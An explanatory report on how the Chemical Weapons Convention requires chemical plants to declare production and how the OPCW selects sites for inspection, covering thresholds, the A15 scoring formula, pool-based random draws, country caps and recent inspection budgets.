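Suppose a multipurpose plant makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, in a campaign the company planned the previous autumn, and never makes it again. The plant also buys 300 tonnes of triethanolamine every year from a domestic supplier and uses it to make detergent ingredients.

The state doesn't declare the plant's use of triethanolamine in any year, because only production counts for Schedule 3. A plant that made the 300 tonnes this one uses would be open to inspection. The supplier's government declares the supplier's production. If the company imported the triethanolamine instead, the country would count it in its import total, which doesn't name companies.

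The thiodiglycol has a longer effect:

| Year | What the state declares about thiodiglycol | Can the OPCW inspect the site under Schedule 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A forecast of 12 tonnes, filed by early November 2025 | Yes |
| 2027 | Production of 12 tonnes in 2026 | Yes |
| 2028 | Production of zero in 2027 | Yes, because 2026 is among the previous three years |
| 2029 | Production of zero in 2028 | Yes, for the same reason |
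| 2030 | Nothing | No |

The treaty also seems to require a forecast of zero for 2027, 2028 and 2029, because the three-year rule applies to both kinds of annual declaration. The UK government mentions only the year in question in its guidance on past Schedule 2 activity, so presumably its National Authority tracks the earlier years itself.

States often leave out these zeros, according to the OPCW. When no declaration arrives, the OPCW can't tell whether the site has dropped below the threshold or someone forgot to file. It encourages states to report that a site has stopped its declarable activities, but such reports are voluntary and, under the wording of Part VII, wouldn't shorten the three years.

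States also make the opposite mistake when a site has operated for years before anyone realises that the treaty applies to it, and they declare only the most recent year. The OPCW sometimes discovers the earlier production only when it first inspects the site. It asks states to correct all the old declarations as far as the company's records allow.

If the plant had made 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol instead of 12, the state would still have had to declare the site each year, but the OPCW couldn't have inspected it under Schedule 2. If the plant had made only 900 kilograms, the state wouldn't have had to declare the site either.

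Schedule 3 production leaves a plant open to inspection for a shorter time. Suppose the plant had made 250 tonnes of triethanolamine itself in 2026 and then stopped. The OPCW could have inspected it in 2026 because of the forecast and in 2027 because of the previous year's production, but not in 2028. In either case, the plant's unlisted products could keep the site open to inspection under separate thresholds.

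### What the gap between the thresholds achieves

A site that makes between 1 and 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol files the same kind of Schedule 2 declaration as a larger one but never receives a routine Schedule 2 inspection. This leaves inspectors more time for larger sites and gives the OPCW a record of the smaller site's location, capacity and past production in case it grows. If a declared plant plans to increase production from 8 tonnes to 12, the state must report this at least five days beforehand, and the OPCW can compare the new figure with those from several previous years.

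The gap doesn't help much against false declarations. If a company makes 15 tonnes and declares 9, the OPCW has no right to the routine Schedule 2 inspection that might uncover the other 6. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as mismatched trade figures, or on another kind of inspection, such as a challenge inspection requested by a member state. The UK's lists of suppliers and customers could help its officials notice a discrepancy, but only if they compare the lists with the declared amounts.

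The inspection threshold depends on what a plant has made or plans to make, not on what it could make. Under Schedule 2, the OPCW can't inspect a multipurpose plant that makes 9 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, even if it has the capacity for 400, but it can inspect a small dedicated plant that makes 11 tonnes and has the capacity for 12. Under Part VII, inspectors must consider a plant's capacity and how easily it could be converted, but only when they assess the risk at a site that has already qualified for inspection. This seems a weakness in a treaty whose negotiators worried about rapid conversion.

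The negotiators' choice to base the threshold on production has some merit, though. A threshold based on declared capacity, which is a full-year figure, would open many multipurpose plants to inspection because of products they rarely make. Companies can also check production against their batch records, whereas capacity may be theoretical.

### What falls below both thresholds

Thresholds apply to calendar years, so whether a plant must declare a chemical can depend on when it makes it. A plant that makes 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol in December and another 900 in January has made 1.8 tonnes in two months, but neither year's production exceeds the one-tonne threshold. The company might have chosen those dates for ordinary commercial reasons. The ban still applies to any quantity of thiodiglycol intended for mustard gas, but the OPCW wouldn't receive a site declaration that might lead it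 to ask questions.

Selling a plant halfway through the year could have a similar effect if each owner counted only its own months. BIS prevents this for Schedule 3 plants already in the system. The two owners can file separately, but they must report their production even if each one's share is below the threshold. BIS returns the declarations only if the combined amount is also below the threshold.

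National totals cover some of what site declarations leave out. Each state reports how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and how much of each Schedule 3 chemical it produced, imported and exported. For Schedule 2, the OPCW applies the same threshold weights to the national total for each activity. If ten firms each process 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol, the state doesn't declare any of their sites, but it includes the 9 tonnes in its total. The UK government collects reports from companies to calculate these totals, and notes that filing one doesn't automatically make a company subject to OPCW inspection.

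The OPCW could compare this total with the amounts declared sites report and work out that 9 tonnes were processed elsewhere. It couldn't tell where, because the total doesn't identify companies. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the totals don't include consumption, so a plant that buys thousands of tonnes of phosgene within its own country doesn't appear in them as a user.

The accuracy of the totals also depends on how each country collects them, which the OPCW leaves to the states. It reports few problems with the figures for production, processing and consumption beyond simple errors. Trade figures are much less reliable, and one country's declared exports have long differed from another's declared imports. Some governments lack the legal powers to collect the data, and some traders and customs officers don't know about the rules. Two countries can declare the same shipment in different years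 if it leaves in December and arrives in January, and one may count a mixture that the other doesn't. When the figures don't match, the OPCW writes to both governments and asks them to work out why.

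## Why must plants that make no listed chemical declare too?

A dye works that has never made a listed chemical may have the same stirred vessels, flexible piping and skilled operators as a plant that makes thiodiglycol. If the CWC covered only plants that handle listed chemicals, the OPCW would have no record of the dye works and no routine right to inspect it. The treaty partly closes this gap with its fourth category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the Indian government's reason for the category, which is that such plants could easily be misused to make chemical weapons, so facilities with that capability need monitoring.

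An OCPF declaration is therefore about what a site could make, but it uses the previous year's output of ordinary organic chemicals as a rough sign of that capability. Nobody has to report how quickly a crew could reconnect the pipes or whether the vessels would withstand corrosive ingredients. A flexible plant that stood idle all year adds nothing to its site's output, although it could make as much as before.

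### Two tests based on last year's output

Under Part IX of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, a state must list every plant site that met at least one of these tests in the previous calendar year:

- The whole site produced by synthesis more than 200 tonnes of unlisted discrete organic chemicals (DOCs).
- At least one plant on the site produced by synthesis more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical, which is an unlisted DOC that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

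The 200-tonne test applies to the combined total of all the products at a site, so a site that makes 6 tonnes each of forty compounds has to declare. The 30-tonne test applies to one chemical in one plant.

The definition of a DOC covers every identifiable carbon compound except carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. Sodium cyanide counts, according to the OPCW, even though chemists generally consider it inorganic. Companies often report sulfuric acid as a PSF chemical, although it isn't a DOC because it contains no carbon. In 1997, member states agreed to exclude polymers, but not the monomers used to make them. A factory that makes PVC from purchased vinyl chloride therefore has nothing to declare for that work, while one that makes its own vinyl chloride has to count it. Unlike the rules for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the DOC rules don't exempt dilute mixtures.

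The words "by synthesis" exclude firms that only blend chemicals, such as a pesticide company that buys its active ingredient and mixes it with other ingredients.

The counting rules for intermediates are odder, because they depend on how the site is divided into plants. If one plant carries out several reaction steps in a row, only the final product counts, or the last DOC if the final product isn't one. If another plant on the same site turns the intermediate into a DOC, both amounts count. Suppose Building 3 makes 110 tonnes of an intermediate and Building 5 turns it into 120 tonnes of a dye ingredient. The site's total is 230 tonnes, so it has to declare. If the two buildings formed a single plant, the same chemistry would count as 120 tonnes and the site wouldn't have to declare.

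Any site that has to declare because it passes the 200-tonne test is also open to routine inspection. For PSF plants, Part IX sets a separate inspection threshold of 200 tonnes of a single PSF chemical. PSF chemicals are themselves DOCs, so a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one will nearly always put its site above 200 tonnes of DOCs as well. The separate threshold therefore seems to add almost nothing. The 30-tonne test adds a group of smaller sites that have to declare but that the OPCW can't routinely inspect, such as a site that makes 40 tonnes of a phosphorus compound and 100 tonnes of other organic chemicals.

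### Why phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine?

Many of the best-known chemical weapons contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Mustard gas contains sulfur, the nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and VX, another nerve agent, contains phosphorus and sulfur. NACWC explains that some PSF compounds are ingredients for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. Experience probably matters too, because a company that already makes organophosphorus pesticides is likely to have equipment that can handle the reactions and staff who know them.

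The three elements are an imperfect marker, though. Lewisite, a blistering agent on Schedule 1, contains none of them, and neither do the nitrogen mustards. The elements also appear in many harmless products, such as the weedkiller glyphosate, which contains phosphorus, and many refrigerants, which contain fluorine. Their presence is therefore a better reason to look at a plant than to suspect it.

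### Why are hydrocarbons and explosives exempt?

A site that makes only explosives doesn't have to declare, just like a benzene works. A site that also makes other organic chemicals loses the exemption, and its declaration has to count its hydrocarbon or explosives plants as well as the others.

Part IX doesn't explain the exemption. Hydrocarbons are probably exempt because refineries and petrochemical works run huge, dedicated plants that would be hard to adapt, and their products contain none of the three elements. Including them would have added many sites of little interest to the list.

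This reasoning works less well for explosives. Explosives makers often run batch reactions with strong acids, and some supply armed forces, so on technical grounds their plants look more relevant than an oil refinery. Governments may have wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of munitions factories. The exemption removes only the routine declaration, so another member state could still request a challenge inspection of an explosives plant.

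### A one-page view of a chemical works

The OCPF declaration is much shorter than the Schedule 2 declaration. A state fills in one form for each OCPF site. For each Schedule 2 site, it fills in five kinds of form about the past year, some of them once for every plant or chemical, and also files a forecast.

| | Schedule 2 site | OCPF site |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Name of each listed chemical | No names, only codes for product groups |
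| Amounts | Actual amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported | A range for all DOCs together: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or over 10,000 |
| Plants | Building number, activities, capacity, and whether dedicated or multipurpose | Approximate number of plants |
| PSF plants | No separate entry | Number of plants, with a production range for each |
| Purposes and customers | Type of product, type of customer, countries of export | Nothing |
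| Future plans | Annual forecast, with notice of certain changes | Nothing |

The product group codes are three-digit codes from the SITC, an international classification for trade statistics, and each covers a broad family of goods rather than a single compound. States used to choose codes for the final products a site sold, but the OPCW now asks for codes that describe the production that makes the site declarable. Under the old practice, a tablet maker that bought its active ingredient could have the same code as one that synthesised it.

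The short form protects commercial secrets, which matters because any member state can ask for the list of OCPF sites, including their locations and main activities. A drug company can comply without revealing to a rival's government which compound it has started to make. The form also takes little work to fill in, because the company needs only a rough total for one past year and doesn't have to report changes to its plans.

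Low cost in turn makes wide coverage practical. Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, put the number of inspectable OCPF sites worldwide at 4,278. That count is more than a decade old, but the Indian figures are newer and show how the categories compare. NACWC's *Declarations* lists the sites that India declared for each year since 2007:

| Declared sites in India | 2007 | 2015 | 2023 |
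|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| OCPF | 360 | 537 | 602 |

In 2023, OCPF sites made up nearly nine-tenths of the Indian total. If a mixed site appears once under each heading, the number of distinct sites is somewhat lower than that total.

The disadvantage is that the OPCW learns very little about capability, even though capability is the reason for having the category. The form has no entry for capacity or for whether a plant is dedicated or multipurpose. A site with five plants that each run one continuous process could submit the same form as a site with five flexible batch plants. The OPCW uses the number of plants, the range, the codes and the PSF entry to score sites for inspection, but it can't score capacity or flexibility because sites don't report them.

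Mistakes are also hard to spot. If a company that only blends pesticides declares itself by accident, its form may look normal, and the OPCW often discovers the error only when inspectors arrive. According to the OPCW, misunderstandings of this kind account for a large proportion of unnecessary OCPF inspections. A few states voluntarily name the chemicals, which makes errors easier to catch.

Out-of-date entries caused further wasted trips. Part IX calls for annual updates, and if none arrives for a site, the OPCW has always assumed that it is still operating as before. Some National Authorities thought leaving a site out of their update would remove it from the list. In other cases, the company hadn't told its government that production had fallen. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that each state replace its whole list every year. States now replace about 99 per cent of the entries annually,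 and the number of wasted inspections has fallen.

### How the category entered the treaty

Negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the idea of three Schedules by the mid-1980s. In the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections in their own countries, including at multipurpose plants and plants that made organophosphorus pesticides. Bob Mathews of the University of Melbourne includes these trials in his history of the OCPF negotiations, *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections* (Mathews 2008).

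Part IX suggests that the negotiators agreed on the category before they agreed on how to use it. States had to declare their OCPF sites within 30 days of joining, but inspections would not start until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless the member states decided otherwise in the third. Gulay and Forman report that inspections began in 2000. Part IX also required member states to re-examine the whole OCPF regime at their first review conference, in light of experience. NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections* dates that conference to April and May 2003.

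The negotiators also left open how to divide inspections between PSF plants and other OCPF sites. Member states could settle this in the third year, and otherwise the OPCW's staff would decide.

### Does the category catch the plants that matter?

That question about PSF plants is part of a larger dispute over whether tonnage is a good guide to risk. A site that makes 500,000 tonnes of methanol a year in one continuous plant would have to declare in the highest range, although the plant can make little else. A contract manufacturer that makes 25 tonnes each of six phosphorus compounds in one multipurpose plant would declare nothing, because its 150-tonne total is below the site threshold and no single compound passes 30 tonnes.

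Of the two, the contract manufacturer would surely interest an arms inspector more, because its plant would be easier to convert. But a plant that spreads its output over more products is less likely to reach a threshold that applies to each chemical separately. If any of the six compounds were a Schedule 2 precursor, 25 tonnes of it would be two and a half times the amount at which routine inspections begin.

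The tonnage tests have some merit. Companies already know roughly how much they make, and inspectors can check it, whereas states don't agree on what "multipurpose" means. Large sites also tend to have many plants, and some of these may be flexible even if the site's main product is a bulk commodity. A much lower threshold would cover the contract manufacturer, but also many small firms of no interest, and the OPCW would need some way to tell them apart.

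A less burdensome remedy would be to add the Schedule 2 form's question about dedicated and multipurpose plants to the OCPF form. This would help the OPCW choose among sites that already declare, but it wouldn't help with plants below the thresholds, which are the harder part of the problem. Scoring sites for inspection has the same limit, because it can correct the balance of inspections only among declared sites.

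### Does fermentation count as synthesis?

Companies increasingly make chemicals with microbes or enzymes instead of conventional reactions. For listed chemicals, NACWC states that production includes biological routes. But Part IX refers to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and member states have never agreed whether fermentation counts as synthesis.

The negotiators may have intended the extra words to limit the requirement to conventional chemistry. OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, gives this reading some support. In the late 1980s, the negotiators concentrated on the processes that states had used to make nerve and blister agents. But industry was already making a substantial number of chemicals biologically, and the negotiators did not explicitly exclude those processes.

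After studying the history of the phrase, the working group concluded that it should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. The full board endorsed this view in 2012. The group also said there might be scientific grounds for exempting some producers, such as makers of alcoholic drinks or biofuels.

Ethanol is a DOC, and dilute mixtures are not exempt. A brewery that makes a little over 5 million litres of 5 per cent beer a year produces more than 200 tonnes of ethanol. Without an exemption for breweries, it would have to declare itself alongside pesticide works, and the OPCW could inspect it for nerve agents.

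The group's findings on how much these plants matter were mixed. It saw no advantage in making nerve or blister agents biologically, and it found no industrial use of biological methods to make PSF chemicals. For ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins on Schedule 1, extraction from natural sources was still simpler than engineering a microbe. But some toxins can kill an adult in doses of a microgram or less, and the group thought biological processes might produce enough of these for a weapon. A 200-tonne threshold is a poor way to find such a risk, because a laboratory-sized vessel could produce a dangerous amount of toxin.

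The most important question for a capability declaration is whether someone could convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern, and the group advised the OPCW's staff to study this. Until there is a good answer, the main argument for including every fermentation plant is that the rules shouldn't treat the same compound differently because of how a company makes it. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the extra declarations would be worth the work. The group cited an estimate that about 10 per cent of chemical production by volume would use biological processes by 2020, so the number of extra sites could be large.

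States follow their own interpretations of "production by synthesis", so some declare biological plants and others don't. The agenda for the board's twenty-fourth session included an update on OPCW staff's work on the phrase, and the agenda for its twenty-sixth included the results of a survey on biological processes. The OPCW last revised its declarations handbook in 2022, and the handbook's definitions for OCPF sites still don't include one for the phrase. Identical fermentation plants in different countries may therefore have different duties, and a country's number of OCPF sites depends partly on how its government interprets the phrase.

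## How many plants are inspected, and how are they picked?

OPCW teams carried out 200 inspections of civilian chemical facilities in 39 countries in 2025. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) lists 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at OCPF sites.

If the number of inspectable OCPF sites was still close to the 4,278 of a decade earlier, those 130 visits reached about 3 per cent of them. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site once in 33 years, so it matters a good deal how the OPCW chooses sites.

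### Risk for Schedule 2, a draw for the rest

Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection. After that, the OPCW's staff largely decide which sites to revisit and how often, based on the risk from the chemical, the characteristics of the site, the work it does and the results of earlier visits. For example, they can return more often to a flexible batch plant that makes a nerve agent precursor than to a site that only blends thiodiglycol into ink.

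The treaty requires that Schedule 3 and OCPF sites be chosen for inspection at random. The staff can weight the draw so that some sites are more likely to be picked, but if a site's latest declaration looks odd, they can't respond by sending a team there.

Part IX lists three weighting factors for selecting OCPF sites: an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals by member states. The states were supposed to agree later on how their proposals would count, but they hadn't when the OPCW designed its current method, so the OPCW calls that method interim.

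A random draw has two advantages when there are thousands of sites. Every inspectable site has some chance of a visit, so no operator can assume its site won't be inspected, and governments can't easily accuse the staff of singling them out. The drawback is that inspectors can make few visits, and some of those go to plants of little interest.

### Countries first, then sites

When OCPF inspections began in April 2000, the OPCW drew a country first and then a site within it. At first, the number of sites a country had declared affected its chance of being drawn. From 2002 to 2007, every country with inspectable sites had the same chance, according to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which describes both methods.

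Because inspections were spread evenly across countries, sites in countries with few of them were inspected far more often than sites in countries with many. At the end of 2006, 77 countries had inspectable OCPF sites, and the OPCW carried out nearly 100 OCPF inspections a year, or about 1.3 per country. At that rate, a site in a country with two sites would be inspected roughly every year and a half on average, and a site in a country with 500 about every 385 years.

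Governments disagreed about how to fix this. In March 2004, the United States and Switzerland proposed keeping the two steps but letting states give "nomination points" to individual sites. In May 2005, a Dutch diplomat leading the talks suggested a single draw that combined geography, technical information and nominations. Nominations would presumably have let a government make an inspection more likely at a site that worried it, without requesting a challenge inspection. They could also have let governments harass their rivals' companies.

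The Director-General ended the stalemate in May 2007 by announcing a simpler method that left out nominations. Since January 2008, the OPCW has drawn sites in one step. Half of a site's chance depends on geography and half on a technical score.

### How the A15 score works

The technical score is now called A15. The OPCW developed its predecessor, A14, in 2000 and revised it for inspections from 2012 onwards by sorting product groups differently, based on what inspectors had found at the sites. The formula, in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), is:

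A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number itself, raised to the power 1.5, so that four plants give 8 and nine give 27 |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | Product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
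| P | Production of PSF chemicals | 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the previous ten years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by ten |

Four groups in the trade classification used for OCPF declarations get the top value of G. They include medicines, pesticides, and a family of organic compounds that contains many organophosphorus and organosulfur chemicals. Plastics mostly get a 3. Alcohols, soaps, fertilisers and synthetic dyes get a 1. The low value for dyes is a little surprising because dye makers often use multipurpose plants, but many dye ingredients belong to other groups and may score higher.

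Because the formula multiplies the factors, scores vary enormously:

| Site, with no inspection in the past ten years unless stated | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four plants, 5,000 tonnes, a PSF plant, top product group | 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 | 1,176 |
| The same site two years after an inspection | 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 0.2 | 235 |
| The same site with no PSF plant | 8 × 3 × 7 × 1 × 1 | 168 |
| Twenty-five plants, over 10,000 tonnes, no PSF plant, lowest product group | 125 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 125 |
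| One pesticide plant making 900 tonnes of a phosphorus compound | 1 × 1 × 7 × 7 × 1 | 49 |
| One plant, 500 tonnes, no PSF plant, lowest product group | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| One plant making 500,000 tonnes of methanol | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |

A site that inspectors have never visited scores at least 1, while one they visited the year before can score as little as 0.1.

The score puts the methanol plant at the bottom of the list despite its huge output, partly because M drops back to 1 at 10,000 tonnes. The OPCW set this value without giving a reason. Presumably the largest producers mostly run dedicated bulk-chemical plants that would be hard to convert, while mid-range sites are more likely to make several products in batches.

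But the cut-off is crude. If the site that scored 1,176 increased production from 9,000 tonnes to 11,000, its score would fall to 392, even though it would still have the same four plants and probably more equipment.

The number of plants also has a large effect on a site's score, and the declared number isn't always reliable. If a company mistakenly counts its sixteen units instead of its four plants, N^1.5 rises from 8 to 64, and the score is eight times as high as it should be. The opposite mistake makes the score much too low.

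The designers of the current method wanted to target inspections better without asking states for more information. Four of the factors come from the existing one-page form, and the fifth comes from the OPCW's inspection records. The score is therefore only an indirect estimate of flexibility. The 25-plant complex in the table may consist entirely of dedicated plants, yet it scores more than twice as high as the pesticide plant, which may be able to switch products in a few days.

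The declared information is also fairly old by the time inspectors arrive. The OPCW drew sites for its 2022 inspections using the declarations it held on 5 November 2021, which described production in 2020. A multipurpose plant could have changed most of its products in the meantime.

### Four pools

From 2008 to 2011, the OPCW kept all the sites that inspectors had never visited in one pool. Since 2012, it has divided them into three, to direct more visits to high-scoring sites. It ranks each country's unvisited sites by A15 score. The top third from every country go into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. A fourth pool, D, contains the sites already visited.

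The OPCW first sets aside some inspections for pool D. Of the rest, it assigns 85 per cent to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. It describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. If it never inspected pool C, a company could work out that a low score meant it would not be inspected.

In 2015, for example, the budget covered 169 OCPF inspections. The OPCW reserved 34 of them, or 20 per cent, for repeat visits, up from 5 per cent between 2005 and 2011. That left 135 first visits, of which about 115 would have come from pool A, 13 or 14 from pool B and 7 from pool C.

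The OPCW ranks sites within each country, so pool A isn't the highest-scoring third of the world's unvisited sites. A country's highest-scoring site goes in pool A even if it scores 5, while a country with a large pesticide industry may have sites scoring 100 in pool B. But if a country has only one unvisited site, the rounding rules put it in pool B, even if it scores 1,176.

Factor A makes no difference in the first three pools, because it has the same value for every unvisited site. In pool D, it makes a site that inspectors visited nine years ago count for three times as much as an otherwise identical site they visited three years ago.

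Inspectors may have visited a mixed site because of its thiodiglycol but never inspected its unlisted products. Gulay and Forman explain that the OPCW treats such a site as already inspected when it draws OCPF sites, which spares the company several visits in quick succession under different headings. Little is lost if the site makes everything in the same equipment, because inspectors have already seen that equipment. But if the unlisted products come from other buildings, those buildings may wait a long time for a visit, since a routine Schedule 2 inspection focuses on the declared Schedule 2 plants.

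Before the official draw, the staff check the declarations, run several simulations and correct errors. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the selection program.

### Why small countries get more than their share

Within each pool, a country's share of the draw depends on the square root of its number of sites. The OPCW gives each country 1 + ½√n geographical points, where n is the number of its sites in the pool. A country with two sites gets 1.7 points, and one with 500 gets 12.2. The second country has 250 times as many sites but only about seven times as many points. Per site, the first country still has about 35 times as many points, but under the equal draw used before 2008 it would have had a 250-fold advantage.

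A country's technical points follow the same pattern and equal 1 + ½√S, where S is the sum of the A15 scores of its sites in the pool. The OPCW divides each kind of points by the world total and averages the two resulting shares to get the country's chance of being picked in each draw. Within the country, it splits the geographical share equally between sites and the technical share in proportion to their scores.

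A high score therefore helps a site mainly against other sites in its own country. Suppose a pool contained just two countries, one with a single site that scores 10 and the other with 100 sites that each score 1,000:

| | Country with one site | Country with 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each site | 10 | 1,000 |
| Geographical points | 1.5 | 6 |
| Technical points | 2.6 | 159.1 |
| Country's chance in one draw | 10.8 per cent | 89.2 per cent |
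| Each site's chance in one draw | 10.8 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

The site that scores 10 is about twelve times as likely to be chosen as any one site that scores 1,000. Real pools contain many countries and a wider mix of scores, but the same rule applies.

The rule wastes visits if the aim is to inspect the most worrying plants, but it makes more sense if the aim is to find out which governments are cheating, because one discovery in a country is enough to justify a much closer look at the rest of its industry.

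Sengupta and Hassan tested the geographical half of the rule against this second aim. They calculated how many countries the OPCW could expect to catch in at least one violation, assuming that every inspection had the same small chance of finding one. In one scenario, the expected number was 0.949 under the equal draw used from 2002 to 2007, 0.978 under the current square-root rule, and 0.982 under the best possible rule.

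By this measure, the current rule is close to the best available, but the differences are so small that the choice of rule hardly seems worth years of argument. The assumption of equal chances also leaves out most of what governments argue about, since they suspect some countries and some plants more than others. India's government paid for part of the research.

Schedule 3 sites face a draw with the same kind of square-root rule for geography, so small countries have an advantage there too.

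### The yearly cap

Under Part IX, the treaty also limits a country's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in a calendar year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in these two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. No OCPF site can receive more than two of these inspections in a year.

The formula reaches 20 at 340 sites, because 5 per cent of 340 is 17. After that, the limit stays the same however many sites a country has:

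| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Most inspections in a year | Average wait per site at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 17 years |
| 700 | 20 | 35 years |
| 1,400 | 20 | 70 years |

Without the ceiling of 20, a country with 1,400 sites could receive up to 73 inspections a year. The ceiling means that each site there would be inspected, on average, at most once every 70 years, which is longer than many chemical plants operate. High-scoring sites would be inspected more often, leaving fewer inspections for the others.

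Such a country could also weaken the targeting without breaking any rule. If it declared another 300 sites with very low scores, about 100 sites would move up from its pool B to its pool A, where they would compete with its most relevant plants for the same 20 visits. A government might do this by accident, for example by declaring firms that only blend chemicals.

If the draw selects more sites in a country than the cap allows, the OPCW gives the extra inspections to other countries, following the order of the selection. The cap therefore shifts inspections away from countries with very large chemical industries, adding to the effect of the square-root rule.

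### How the draw performed in 2022

The OPCW's staff assess the method every year. Their assessment for 2022, *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), covers a plan of 162 OCPF inspections, although the budget that year paid for only 110. The report's figures therefore describe all the sites the method chose, including those inspectors did not visit.

Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22 per cent of all inspectable OCPF sites and 40 per cent of the planned inspections, so a high-scoring site was about 2.4 times as likely to be on the plan as a lower-scoring one. The 40 per cent share is clearly better than an unweighted draw would give, but well below the 54 per cent that the OPCW projected in 2011, when it introduced the pools.

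Nearly all the targeting came from the division into pools. The median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, and about 70 per cent of the inspections came from pool A. Within each pool, the OPCW found that the score had little or no effect. Its figures for pool A in 2022 suggest something worse:

| A15 score | Share of inspectable sites in pool A | Share of planned inspections from pool A |
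|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 14 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 10 to under 100 | 49 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 100 or more | 37 per cent | 42 per cent |

The lowest-scoring group received the most inspections relative to its size. A site that scored under 10 was about one and a half times as likely to be on the plan as one that scored 100 or more. The pattern was similar in 2021. The most likely explanation is that many low-scoring sites in pool A are in countries with few sites, where the square-root rule raises each site's chance of being picked, while many high-scoring sites are in countries with large industries, some of which reach the cap.

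The OPCW concluded that the method achieves its goal of better targeting without extra declarations. It does target better than a draw that ignores scores, but that is a low standard. Pools based on worldwide rankings would target inspections better still, but they would also send more teams to the few countries with the most relevant plants, making it harder to spread inspections widely.

Member states want inspections spread across many countries. Guidelines from October 2011 call for at least 50 per cent of the countries with inspectable facilities, and preferably 60 per cent, to receive an industry inspection each year. Facilities that inspectors haven't visited get priority, and no country should go more than about eight years between inspections. The plan for 2022 included 42 of 79 countries, or 53 per cent.

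The regional figures for OCPF sites show who gains from this:

| Regional group | Share of inspectable sites | Share of planned inspections, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Western Europe and others | 31 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Eastern Europe | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Africa | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

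The cap weakened the link between the number of inspectable sites in a country and the number drawn for inspection there. The OPCW found a correlation of 0.98 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, before it applied the cap and moved the extra inspections elsewhere. Afterward, the correlation was 0.89.

Chance still made a considerable difference to how many inspections a country received. Countries that had declared between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive from two to nine inspections in 2022.

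The OPCW had last changed the method in 2019, because the number of countries receiving inspections had fallen steadily since 2016 and some governments complained that inspectors kept returning to the same sites. After the changes, the number of countries on the plan rose to 46 in 2020, though it was down to 41 for OCPF inspections in 2022. Recently inspected sites became less likely to be selected again, and the average time between visits to the same site rose markedly. Planned repeat visits fell from 34 in 2020 to 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022.

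### Fewer inspections, and who should get them

For years, the OPCW's budget provided for 241 industry inspections annually. Numbers fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the total in 2025 was still 41 below the old level:

| | 2015, budgeted | 2025, carried out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 | +7 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 | −9 |
| OCPF | 169 | 130 | −39 |
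| Total | 241 | 200 | −41 |

The whole reduction came from the two categories in which the OPCW picks sites at random, while Schedule 2 inspections increased. These priorities make sense if listed chemicals are the main danger, but they leave fewer inspections for flexible plants that don't make them.

In November 2025, member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The budget decision, OPCW (2025), sets aside €33.2 million in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027 for all verification work, including work unrelated to industry.

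India objected to the lower figure for 2026. Before the vote, its statement *Administrative and Financial Matters* argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections without raising its budget in cash terms. It suggested using money left over from 2024, such as late payments by member states, if funds ran short in 2027. When the budget came up for approval, India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* repeated the point and called a return to 241 a restoration, not an increase.

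The budget partly supports India's argument. Verification spending rises by less than €1 million between 2026 and 2027, while the number of industry inspections rises by 31. India's own limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections would stay at 20 a year, because it declared more than 600 of these sites in 2023.

Britain takes a similar position. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the planned return to 241 inspections, and its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called again for the higher number in March 2026.

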